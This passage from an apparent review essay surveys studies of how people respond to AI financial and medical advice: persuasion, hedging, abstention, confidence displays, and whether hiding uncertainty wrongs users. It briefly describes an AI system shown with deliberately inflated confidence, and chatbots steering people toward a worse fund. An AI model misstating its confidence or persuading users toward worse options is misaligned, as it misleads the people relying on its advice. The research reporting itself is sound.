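The researchers also had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, without telling it whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The chatbots averaged 6.22 out of 9 and the humans 4.73. This difference accounted for much of the chatbots' advantage, but that explanation is nearly circular, because rated persuasiveness is so close to the effect it is meant to explain. The rater was also the same model as the adviser, although Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results.

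People had some sense of when the advice was bad. They rated their satisfaction with the ordinary chatbot 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. But most people who were recommended the worse fund still took it, even though they had all the figures they needed to check the advice.

### People who keep their own plan

People don't always follow AI so readily. In the experiment in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), investors chose a pension portfolio, received an AI recommendation and could then revise their choice. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the first choice and the recommendation each person closed. Someone who started with 40% in shares, received a recommendation of 60% and moved to 45% would have closed a quarter of it.

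Investors who wrongly believed that their own portfolio beat the recommendation on both of the study's criteria moved about 14% of the way toward the recommendation, while other investors moved about 26%. Where the recommendation was the better portfolio, this is under-reliance, and it was greater among the overconfident investors. The researchers didn't assign overconfidence at random, so something else about these investors may explain the difference, though the researchers found no sign that they were less competent.

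Two differences between the experiments could explain much of the contrast. Pension investors could move a little towards the advice, while people in the fund experiment had to pick one of two funds. The pension investors had also already built their own portfolios, whereas people in the fund experiment could ask the chatbot before deciding.

Advice may matter less still when a decision depends on a person's values, since people need an expert less when deciding how generous to be than when comparing fund fees. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT and others with another person. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind changed how much they gave.

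### Good advisers and likeable ones

If investment results are a poor guide to an adviser's quality, people might judge the adviser by the conversation instead. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested how well people do this in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* They recruited 64 people at a university and analysed the results of 60.

Each participant played an investor described in a short story, such as a cautious person who wanted regular dividends. An AI adviser first asked about the investor's preferences, then discussed four companies one at a time. The participant ranked the companies by how much they would want to invest in each. A financial expert had already scored how well each company suited the investor, so the researchers had a correct ranking that didn't depend on later share prices.

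They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. For four companies without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{10}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a company's position in one ranking and its position in the other. A perfect match scores 1, swapping the top two companies gives 0.8, and reversing the whole order gives −1. Random rankings average zero.

Every participant tried two advisers. One group compared a generic adviser with one that used the preferences it had collected. The other group compared two personalised advisers, one with an extroverted personality and one with a conscientious one.

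| Adviser | All participants | Adviser had learned most preferences | Adviser had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.11 | – | – |
| Personalised | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| Personalised, extroverted | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Personalised, conscientious | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

Personalisation helped when the adviser understood the investor, but when it didn't, people's rankings tended toward the reverse of the expert's, a worse result than with the generic adviser. Some misunderstandings arose because participants confused terms such as growth stocks and value stocks, and others because the AI invented preferences. For the investor who liked risk, the AI captured only 53% of the preferences on average, close to chance, while a human expert captured 89%.

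Participants barely noticed the difference personalisation made. On a seven-point scale, they gave the generic adviser 5.76 for understanding their needs and the personalised one 5.72. They rated the personalised adviser clearly higher only on providing the knowledge they needed. With 29 people, the comparison could have missed a modest difference in trust. The participants were also acting out someone else's needs, which may have made it harder to tell whether the adviser had understood those needs.

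In the other group, people were more willing to use the extroverted adviser again (5.46 against 4.89), even though they ranked the companies less accurately after talking to it. The evidence that they trusted it more is weaker, because emotional trust was significantly higher only among people whose preferences both advisers had understood (5.24 against 4.71). The paper also does not report whether the difference in accuracy between the two personalities was statistically significant.

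This study comes closer to testing the effect of stated confidence than the fund experiment does. The conscientious adviser used more uncertain and negative words, and some participants described it as less confident. The extroverted adviser emphasised the attractions of each investment and tended to pass over serious drawbacks. But the two differed in so many ways that we can't tell whether people disliked the uncertainty, the bad news or the duller personality. Another limitation is that all the advisers used Llama-3.1 8B, a small model that is now old.

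### The same advice in different words

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, varied only the style of the advice. They had GPT-5.3 Instant answer eight questions about topics such as credit card debt and emergency savings, then rewrote each answer once in the style of a professional planner and once in the style of an online forum, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same.

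The 285 US adults in the experiment each rated four answers. They rated the expert style higher than the AI style on nine of ten measures, including trust and willingness to follow the advice. These differences were small to moderate, at 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. The two styles did not differ significantly on the tenth measure, acknowledgement of risk. Participants who saw no label identifying the source of the advice still rated the expert style higher on eight measures.

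False labels could affect how people rated the text. People who saw the AI-style text with an expert label rated its overall quality 0.47 standard deviations higher than people who saw it with no label, and thought it fitted the situation better.

These results seem to conflict with those of Greubel and colleagues, whose chatbots persuaded more people than professional advisers did. But Kapadia's team wrote and edited the expert answers in advance, while the professionals in the fund experiment had to type their replies live. Participants' choices in the fund experiment also affected their pay, whereas Kapadia's participants only said what they would do. And a developer can replace a chatbot's AI style with that of a financial planner without improving its advice.

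In their fuller analysis, Kapadia and colleagues found that people's concern about harm varied with the kind of decision. It was 0.44 standard deviations higher when the stakes were high, and 0.29 lower when an established principle could settle the question. This pattern is sensible, but people who worry about advice may still miss the mistake in it.

### Advice built on one answer

A recommendation can also look more personal than it is. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four OpenAI models profiles of 1,000 invented clients. Each profile listed facts such as age, income, savings, debts, dependants, investment timeline and risk tolerance. The models had to build a portfolio for each client from 20 products and explain their choices.

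The researchers then trained simpler statistical models to predict the recommendations from the client's details and measured how much weight each detail carried. The client's stated risk tolerance carried 88% of the weight in predicting GPT-4o's allocation to shares, and 55% in predicting that of the newer GPT-5.4.

They summarised this with a concentration score, the sum of the squared weights:

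$$FC = \sum_{j} s_j^2$$

The score would be 0.1 if ten details had equal weight and 1 if only one mattered. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for shares, nearly all of it from risk tolerance ($0.882^2 \approx 0.78$).

Risk tolerance measures how willing someone is to take risks, but the rules on suitable advice require an adviser to also consider whether they can afford to. A woman of 64 may call herself an aggressive investor, but if she needs her savings in two years, they would have little time to recover from a crash. If an AI adviser mentions her age but hardly takes it into account, she may think it has dealt with a risk that it has mostly ignored.

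Web search didn't reliably reduce the weight models gave to risk tolerance when allocating money to shares. That weight fell to 81% for GPT-4o and 51% for GPT-5.4, but rose for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. Web search made portfolios more diversified, but the GPT-5.4 models also recommended more similar portfolios to different clients.

Ross and Lo's evidence does not fully support their conclusion that current models are probably not suitable financial advisers. They did not test human advisers in the same way, and a client's attitude to risk should strongly influence how much the client holds in shares. The invented profiles combined details at random, so they included clients an adviser would rarely meet. The method shows that the models relied heavily on one answer, but it does not show how much money a real client would lose as a result.

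### A lifetime of AI advice

The most favourable evidence comes from comparing AI advice with what people do. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked roughly 1,000 US adults to write the prompts they would use to get advice on spending and investing. The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22 to 89, in which people followed the advice of GPT-5.2, OpenAI's latest model at the time.

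For each year of a simulated person's life, the program picked a prompt written by someone of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced its figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 gave advice, which a second model turned into amounts to spend, save and invest. The program then drew random changes in pay, employment and investment returns, and the next year began with the money left.

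The benchmark was life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should manage money over time, which roughly recommends saving during working life, spending those savings in retirement, and holding a smaller share of wealth in stocks with age. On most of these points, GPT-5.2's advice was closer to the theory than the respondents' own behaviour. A third of respondents owned no shares, while more than 99% of the simulated people owned some at some point. In every age group, over a fifth of respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, but virtually all the simulated people had more than that by 30. The simulated people put most of their share investments in diversified funds and only small amounts in single companies, gold or cryptocurrency.

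The model's answers also covered things that people hadn't asked about. Only 6% of respondents mentioned having cash available for emergencies, but 83% of the answers did. This is encouraging, since the medical models often left out something important, but an emergency fund is standard advice and much easier to include than a rare test.

The advice was weaker when circumstances changed. When a simulated person lost their job, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2's advice led them to cut their spending by about half too, even when they had savings for this purpose. The model also relied on rules of thumb, and about 31% of the savings rates it recommended were exact multiples of 10%.

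GPT-5.2 also recommended saving too much by the theory's standards. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, $\beta$, which is how much a person values a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. It is normally a little below 1. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's advice best suited someone with a $\beta$ of 1.044. That person would value a benefit forty years away at $1.044^{40} \approx 5.6$ times its value today, and hardly anyone does. Still, saving too much is a safer mistake than saving nothing, particularly for people who start with very little.

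The researchers fixed some of these problems with a better prompt, which gave the person's full financial details, stated assumptions about the economy and asked for professional advice based on life-cycle planning. With this prompt, spending fell less after a job loss, rules of thumb became less common and the implied $\beta$ dropped to 0.99. Portfolios still drifted with the market, because the advice was mostly about where to put new savings and seldom about moving existing money.

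The simulated investors held fewer shares after 45, so the model must have responded to age, either directly or through what people of different ages wrote. That seems to conflict with Ross and Lo's finding that risk tolerance dominates. The results probably differ because every client in their study had an explicit risk label, while only 43% of the people who wrote prompts mentioned their attitude to risk. The studies also used different models, and shareholdings fell less with age than the theory recommends.

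The simulation assumes that everyone follows the model's advice exactly, every year for 68 years. This exaggerates the benefit, since many people already know that they should save more and don't. The investors in the pension experiment closed only a fraction of the gap between their own portfolio and the recommended one. A real comparison would give some savers access to AI advice, withhold it from others, and follow both groups' accounts for several years.

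The advice also depends on who writes the prompt. When the simulation used only women's prompts, people had about $60,000 (4.1%) less at age 60 than when it used only men's, mainly because the model recommended holding fewer shares. To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues added statements such as "I am a man" at random to prompts that didn't mention gender. In the August 2026 version of their paper, they attribute two thirds of the difference in recommended share holdings to what men and women wrote, and the other third to the model giving different advice when the same prompt carried a different gender label. A woman who reads her own answer can't see that a man with the same question would have received different advice.

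## Does stating uncertainty lead to better decisions?

Stating uncertainty can improve decisions, mainly when the answers marked as uncertain are wrong and people have some way to check them. Expressing doubt about correct answers can make people reject good advice. Developers therefore need to identify which answers are doubtful, and that is much harder than adding "I'm not sure" to more of them.

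### Saying "I'm not sure"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 US adults eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer from memory. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from real Copilot replies. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. A fourth group had no AI, and everyone could look things up.

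One group saw only answers without a hedge. In the second group, a random half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In the third group, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same.

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. With impersonal hedges, agreement was 77.6% and accuracy was 67.9%, but both differences from the group that saw no hedges could be due to chance. The table shows how often people answered correctly when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

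| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Plain answers only | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92.9% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

(The paper's text gives 92.2% where its chart gives 92.9%.)

When the AI's answer was wrong, a first-person hedge raised participants' accuracy by 8.4 points; when it was right, the hedge lowered accuracy by 3.7. Impersonal hedges raised accuracy by 15.2 points on wrong answers and lowered it by 11.7 on right ones. The first-person group did better overall because its members were also more careful with wrong answers that carried no hedge (43.6% accuracy, against 33.0% in the plain group). Kim and colleagues had not planned this breakdown in advance, so the details are less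 certain than the overall result.

These figures give a rough idea of when a hedge is worth adding. If $q$ is the chance that an answer is wrong, $a$ the gain from hedging a wrong answer and $b$ the cost of hedging a right one, a hedge raises accuracy when

$$qa > (1-q)\,b \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

Hedges placed at random improve accuracy only if the AI's error rate is above about 31% for first-person hedges ($3.7/12.1$) or 43% for impersonal ones ($11.7/26.9$). Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so even random hedges helped. If a chatbot were wrong only 10% of the time and people reacted in the same way, random first-person hedges would lower accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points and impersonal ones by about 9.

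That calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If following a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the threshold for a first-person hedge falls to about 4%. A chatbot should therefore express doubt at a much lower chance of error when giving a drug dose than when explaining a medical term.

People without AI did best, at 74.2%. About 93% of their answers drew on a web search, compared with 19% in the plain group, so the AI seems to have replaced checking. Hedges brought some checking back, as people in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study also noticed expressed doubt, but their answers didn't improve, perhaps because they had to rely on what they already knew.

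### Warnings, highlights and withheld answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three other remedies in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers selected roughly equal amounts of good and bad advice.

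One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice followed by a fixed disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw words highlighted in pink if the model had given them a probability below about 61%, and in red if below about 37%. A fourth saw advice that gave the reasoning but withheld the answer.

The table covers the logic questions on which the advice differed from a person's first answer.

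| | Followed advice that would have helped | Kept own answer when the advice would not have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% |
| Withheld answer | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and withheld answers helped people resist bad advice. They also seemed to make people follow good advice less often, though this could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following good advice and resisting bad advice. People were 1.17 times as likely to follow good advice as bad when the advice was plain, and 1.62 times as likely when it came with the disclaimer.

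This result is surprising because the warning is the same on right and wrong answers. The warning may have prompted people to reread the question, which helps with a logic puzzle, but the man with the sore back would not learn from rereading his question that his blood thinner matters.

The result may also be due to chance. It rests on two questions and a p-value of 0.04, and the researchers ran dozens of comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. The improvement did not appear when people estimated the contents of jars, and no remedy significantly improved final accuracy on the logic questions.

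Withholding the answer was more clearly harmful on the jar task, where people had to finish a calculation to find out what the AI recommended. Only 67% moved towards advice that would have helped, compared with 91% of those who saw the advice in full. Bo and colleagues suggest that many people didn't think the arithmetic was worth the effort.

### Doubt about each word or step

A long answer can contain both a well-established fact and a guess, so one confidence level for the whole answer may hide which part needs checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, another saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step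 of the argument, and a fourth saw shading on individual words.

| | Agreed with the AI | Correct answers | Clicked a source link |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 65.7% | 55.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | No significant change |
| Each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 31.8% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | No significant change |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. With the step-by-step diagram, people checked answers less, and web searches fell from 34.2% to 24.7% of questions. People may have treated the diagram as a substitute for looking at a source. One participant said they hadn't verified the answers because the AI seemed to "summarize all key information".

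The problem may have been the signals themselves. The word shading showed how likely the model was to choose each word, so it could flag a harmless choice of wording and miss a wrong dose. The other scores came from asking the model how sure it was, and the researchers deliberately did not correct its usual overconfidence.

Each level of detail also had its own calculation method and visual design, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of detail. But it gives developers a reason to test an uncertainty display on users before assuming it makes them more careful.

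### A traffic light for physicians

The most encouraging medical result comes from a signal that varied from case to case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi and colleagues, posted June 2026), 72 physicians who had training in AI assessed six written cases. They could consult six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors that the researchers had planted.

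Half of the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The others also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a confidence rating for each recommendation, with a red, orange or green light.

According to the trial's registered plan, three models each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the researchers took the average:

$$\bar{c} = \frac{c_{\text{Claude Sonnet 4.5}} + c_{\text{Gemini 2.5 Pro}} + c_{\text{GPT-5.1}}}{3}$$

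The light was red if the average rating, $\bar{c}$, was below ChatGPT's average accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's average accuracy is 90%, ratings of 95%, 85% and 60% give a red light because they average 80%. Three ratings of 95% give an orange light.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each. That would be roughly half of the 28-point drop that wrong advice seemed to cause in the group's first trial, though that trial used different cases and a different model. Because every physician in the treatment group saw both cues, we can't tell how much the traffic light contributed.

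Using planted errors probably made the traffic light look more effective than it is. GPT-5.1 was both the adviser and one of the three raters, and it could easily flag a mistake that a researcher had written into its recommendation. It would be less likely to flag a mistake of its own, and the other two models may miss some of the same mistakes. A trial with natural errors would show how much of the benefit remains.

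### Abstention

A system can withhold a doubtful answer instead of hedging it. In the earlier example, the system got 54 of its 60 high-confidence answers right and 16 of its 40 low-confidence ones. If it withholds the 40 low-confidence answers, its error rate falls from 30% to 10%, but users also lose 16 right answers.

If users follow the 60 answers they receive and get a share $h$ of the other 40 questions right on their own, they end up with $54 + 40h$ right answers. They would get 70 right by following the AI on all 100 questions, so they gain only if $h$ is above 40%.

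Developers usually estimate the benefit of withholding an AI's answer by assuming that people then decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 US clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). The cases came from real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination. Each cause needs its own treatment, so the clinicians made three decisions per patient.

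Participants handled three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few right ones. The table covers the decisions where the AI was wrong or would have abstained.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
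| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the AI's bad predictions stopped them from causing unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed as many necessary treatments as when they saw them. Missing a treatment may be the worse mistake for these patients. Every clinician in the abstention group had confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction did not mean "no". Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have read it as a "no" anyway, or focused on the conditions the AI did mention.

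Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work and by 2 points among those who had. Experience may help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. The test also favored abstention because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to identify wrong predictions, whereas a real system would fail to catch some of them.

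People may also misread why a system withholds advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) points out that the system may be uncertain, the task may be hard, or the system may expect its advice to add little. A patient who gets no answer about chest pain should not conclude that the chatbot had nothing useful to add.

Models also differ in when they abstain. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tested three models on the same incomplete clinical cases, where they could give a decision, ask for more information or defer to a person. Any two of them chose different actions in 34% to 62% of cases, depending on the pair. After one of the models, Qwen, asked for more information, it went on to decide in 68% of cases when it received relevant facts and 57% when it received facts chosen at random. Its decisions were right about two thirds of the time either way.

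### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to change when people see the advice, while leaving the advice itself unchanged. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) describes cognitive forcing as a family of techniques that interrupt quick, intuitive judgement and prompt people to consider evidence they may have overlooked. A simple version requires people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, so that they have something to compare the advice with.

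There is only weak recent evidence that answering before consulting an AI improves decisions. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first had slightly lower final scores than those who saw the AI's analysis first. The AI often repeated the diagnoses of physicians who went first, so a system that kept the two opinions separate might do better.

Bad advice can sway people even after they have committed to an answer. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered before seeing the advice, but in the plain group 56% of the bad advice on logic questions changed people's answers. Many of them were no worse off, because their first answer was also wrong. But Fregosi and colleagues' participants had answered first too, and many still gave up a right answer to follow wrong advice that sounded confident.

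Deciding first is also harder for some people than for others. A doctor can write down a diagnosis, and a saver comparing two funds can at least pick one, but someone with an unfamiliar pain may have no answer to commit to.

### Lost trust and routine warnings

Frequent hedging could lower trust in all of an AI's answers, including the good ones. Kim and colleagues found some sign of this. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again than people who saw plain answers (2.91 versus 3.25 on a five-point scale), although both groups rated its trustworthiness about the same. They did not distrust every answer, since they still answered correctly 93% of the time when the AI gave a right answer without a hedge. Impersonal hedges didn't reduce willingness to use the system.

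In Bo's experiment, people who saw highlighted words rated the advice less accurate and less helpful than people who saw plain advice did. A company that adds such signals may therefore lose users to a rival whose chatbot sounds more certain, even if the signals help the users who stay.

People may also stop noticing warnings once they become routine, which Bo and colleagues call alarm fatigue. Most of these experiments took less than half an hour, so they can't show whether hedges still work after months of daily use. Hedges will probably lose their effect if most of them are false alarms. If a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and hedges at random, nine out of ten hedges will be attached to correct answers, so it is sensible for users to learn to ignore them.

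Under-reliance is the best documented of these problems. Kim's participants did about 12 points worse when right answers came with impersonal hedges, and abstention led Jabbour's clinicians to leave more patients without treatment they needed. If under-reliance is common enough, a system might do more good by sounding surer than it should.

### When exaggerated confidence helps

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested that possibility in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. People judged which period a painting came from, which city a photograph showed, whether a comment was sarcastic, or how much someone earned. They answered on a sliding scale, then saw the advice with its confidence level and could change their answer. In the first round of data, they kept their original answer about half the time.

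The researchers used those data to predict when people would respond to advice, then searched for the distortion of the AI's confidence that would produce the best final answers. If $p$ is the original confidence in the recommended answer, its log-odds are $A = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the confidence on screen is

$$g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha A + \beta)}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, nothing changes. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the screen shows 60% confidence as 80% and 90% as 96%. This distortion spoils calibration, but it doesn't change the recommendation or the order of the answers by confidence, so people can still see which answers are more doubtful.

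Exaggerated confidence levels led to more accurate final answers on average. When the researchers repeated two of the tasks with new participants in the UK, exaggeration raised accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities compared with honest confidence levels.

The conditions favoured exaggeration because the advice was much more accurate than people's own answers. It was right 90% of the time for paintings and about 87% for cities, while people working alone in the first round were right 64% and 71% of the time. They had also given an answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Most people in that position should give the advice more weight, so exaggeration helps on average, even though it also makes wrong advice more persuasive.

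Encouraging people to rely more on AI advice would help less where they already follow most of it. Shaw and Nave's participants followed most of ChatGPT's answers when they consulted it, whether those answers were right or wrong, so there was little under-reliance to correct.

Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts or give people feedback on each answer, and they assumed people's reactions would not change over time. Someone who kept seeing "96%" on answers that were right 90% of the time might learn to discount the figure, and the system would then have to exaggerate more to have the same effect. The researchers agree that their method can mislead users, and they don't recommend it for practical use.

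### Putting doubt where the errors are

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, come closest to separating the effect of a hedge from that of where it appears. They showed 210 UK participants recordings of a puzzle game in which a human described a piece and an AI chose and placed it. Most participants couldn't see the board the AI was using, so they had to judge from the AI's message whether to accept the move.

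| The AI's message | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With a description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| With a description, and hedges on known errors | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| With a description, and hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |

For the hedges on known errors, the researchers used the correct answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Compared with a description alone, these hedges cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and acceptance of right moves by 5.

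For the hedges from the model's own uncertainty, they asked the model how likely each available piece was to be the intended one. They then calculated the entropy of its answer, which measures how widely it spread its belief:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The message included a hedge when $H$ exceeded 1.34, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely pieces. But on the moves in this study, the model's confidence predicted whether a move was right no better than chance. Because of where they were placed, hedges with the same wording now did harm, cutting acceptance of right moves by 18 points and of wrong moves by only 7.

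No real system can use the correct answers to decide where to hedge, so the better of these results is a target to aim for. Current signals are often some way short of it. On a larger set of moves, a rule that hedged the more uncertain half caught 57% to 68% of the errors and flagged 41% to 48% of the right moves, depending on the model. If a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time had a signal that caught 60% of its errors and flagged 45% of its right answers, the share of warnings that fell on real errors would be

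$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.45} \approx 13\%$$

About seven in eight warnings would be false alarms. A signal is worth interrupting people with only if it varies strongly with the actual chance of error.

Describing the chosen piece cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and hardly changed acceptance of right ones, without any estimate of uncertainty. It worked because people could compare what the AI had done with what the player had asked for. A medical chatbot could similarly add "this assumes you take no other medicines" to its advice about ibuprofen. The man with the sore back could correct that assumption without knowing anything about drug interactions, and the chatbot wouldn't have to guess that he takes a blood thinner.

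People also need to know what to do when a claim is uncertain. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that picks out the doubtful claims in a long answer, explains the concern about each one and suggests how to respond. Eighteen people with limited time to check an answer worked more efficiently with the tool than with ordinary confidence cues, and found the task less demanding. The sample is small, but the result fits Kim's finding that participants searched the web more often when they saw a first-person hedge.

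A warning about uncertainty has to arrive while there is still time to act on it. A saver warned about exit fees before transferring a pension can ask the provider what they are, but the same warning in next year's statement comes too late to affect the transfer.

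## Is hiding uncertainty wrong in itself, or only when it causes harm?

Hiding uncertainty can wrong someone even when the advice is right, because it takes away their choice about which risks to take. How serious the wrong is depends on what they stand to lose. Someone who judges actions only by their results would agree that hiding uncertainty is wrong in most cases, but not when a confident answer leads to better decisions than one that admits doubt.

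Suppose a man with chest pain is deciding whether to go to hospital. An unneeded visit would cost him 1, counting time, money and worry, and staying at home with a real emergency would cost him 50. If $p$ is the chance of an emergency, he should go when

$$50p > 1 \times (1-p) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{1}{51} \approx 2\%$$

A man asks a chatbot about his symptoms. It is 95% sure that he has strained a muscle, but it replies, "It is a strained muscle." If the other 5% is the chance of an emergency, the reply omits the risk that should send him to hospital, and he stays at home. Among 100 such men, five would have an emergency. If a missed emergency counts as 50 units of harm and an unnecessary hospital visit as 1, keeping them all at home would cause 250 units of harm, while sending them all to hospital would cause 95.

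The chatbot would score 95% on a test that graded only the diagnosis, but the choice of what to do should often be based on a less likely explanation.

Suppose two retired women each plan to take $20,000 a year from their savings, and each has an 80% chance that the money will last for life. A chatbot tells both of them, "Your money will last." One also has a pension of $30,000 a year, so running out would cut her income from $50,000 to $30,000. The other has a pension of $5,000, so her income would fall from $25,000 to $5,000. The first woman might well accept the risk, and rounding 80% up to "will" does her little harm. The second would probably want to spend less now.

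In the hospital example, 95 of the 100 men came to no harm and saved a trip. If only actual harm counts, the chatbot didn't wrong them. But nobody could tell beforehand which five were in danger, so someone who judges advice by its expected results would still say all 100 got bad advice. Autonomy and honesty give further reasons to think the reply wronged them all.

### Autonomy

The man should decide how much risk to take, because he, not the adviser, will suffer if the pain is a heart attack. The figures of 1 and 50 also depend on him. If he is alone with a small child, an unneeded visit might count as 5 instead of 1, which raises the threshold to $5/55$, or about 9%. He could then reasonably stay at home with a 5% risk. A chatbot that hid its doubt and told him to go would have made the wrong choice for him, and more medical knowledge would not have prevented it.

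Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) note in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* that many bioethicists consider a decision autonomous when it is voluntary, intentional and informed. The man's decision to stay at home is voluntary and intentional, but he lacks the information that matters most.

Cox and colleagues also tested whether people want this information. They showed 111 members of the UK public two videos of a doctor explaining either a headache or a change in bowel habit. The doctor acknowledged uncertainty in one video and left it out of the other. Seventy-one people preferred the more candid doctor, even though that video raised worry by an average of 1.14 points on a ten-point scale.

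People also rated each video straight after watching it, and their satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the two. The preference appeared only when people compared the videos. A company that relies on satisfaction scores could therefore miss that most of its users would like to hear more about how uncertain its chatbot's answers are.

The participants were older and better educated than the general population, and they were imagining themselves as patients. People's preferences also don't determine what they have a right to know. But the result is evidence against the assumption that patients would rather have a simple answer.

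People can exercise autonomy without studying probabilities. Forty of the 111 participants preferred the less candid doctor, and a person can freely choose to ask only for a recommendation. But a chatbot that leaves out uncertainty without being asked to makes that choice for the user.

### Honesty

A flat statement implies that the speaker has good enough grounds for it. Philosophers call the rules about what counts as good enough "norms of assertion." The best known is Timothy Williamson's knowledge norm, which Kvanvig, in *Norms of Assertion*, describes as the rule that one shouldn't say what one doesn't know to be true. By that standard, an adviser who sees a one in twenty chance of another cause shouldn't say "It is a strained muscle," because the adviser doesn't know that it is.

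The knowledge norm is controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion*, some philosophers think the standard varies with context, so that a justified belief is sometimes enough. This view fits the examples better. A 95% chance is enough for a friend explaining why your shoulder hurts after a day's gardening, but not for someone deciding whether to call an ambulance. "Your money will last" might pass as loose talk with the woman with a large pension, but not with the woman who depends on her savings.

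Dishonest advice can also wrong someone without harming them. Almotahari (2025) argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that cooperative speakers care about getting things right for the people they talk to, and that this care is a kind of respect. A human adviser who states a guess as a fact fails to show that respect, even if the guess is correct.

Good calibration doesn't make an answer honest if the answer leaves out the model's uncertainty. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives the example of a model that reports 70% confidence on 50 trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if every answer reads "The answer is X," users who believe them will be wrong 30% of the time.

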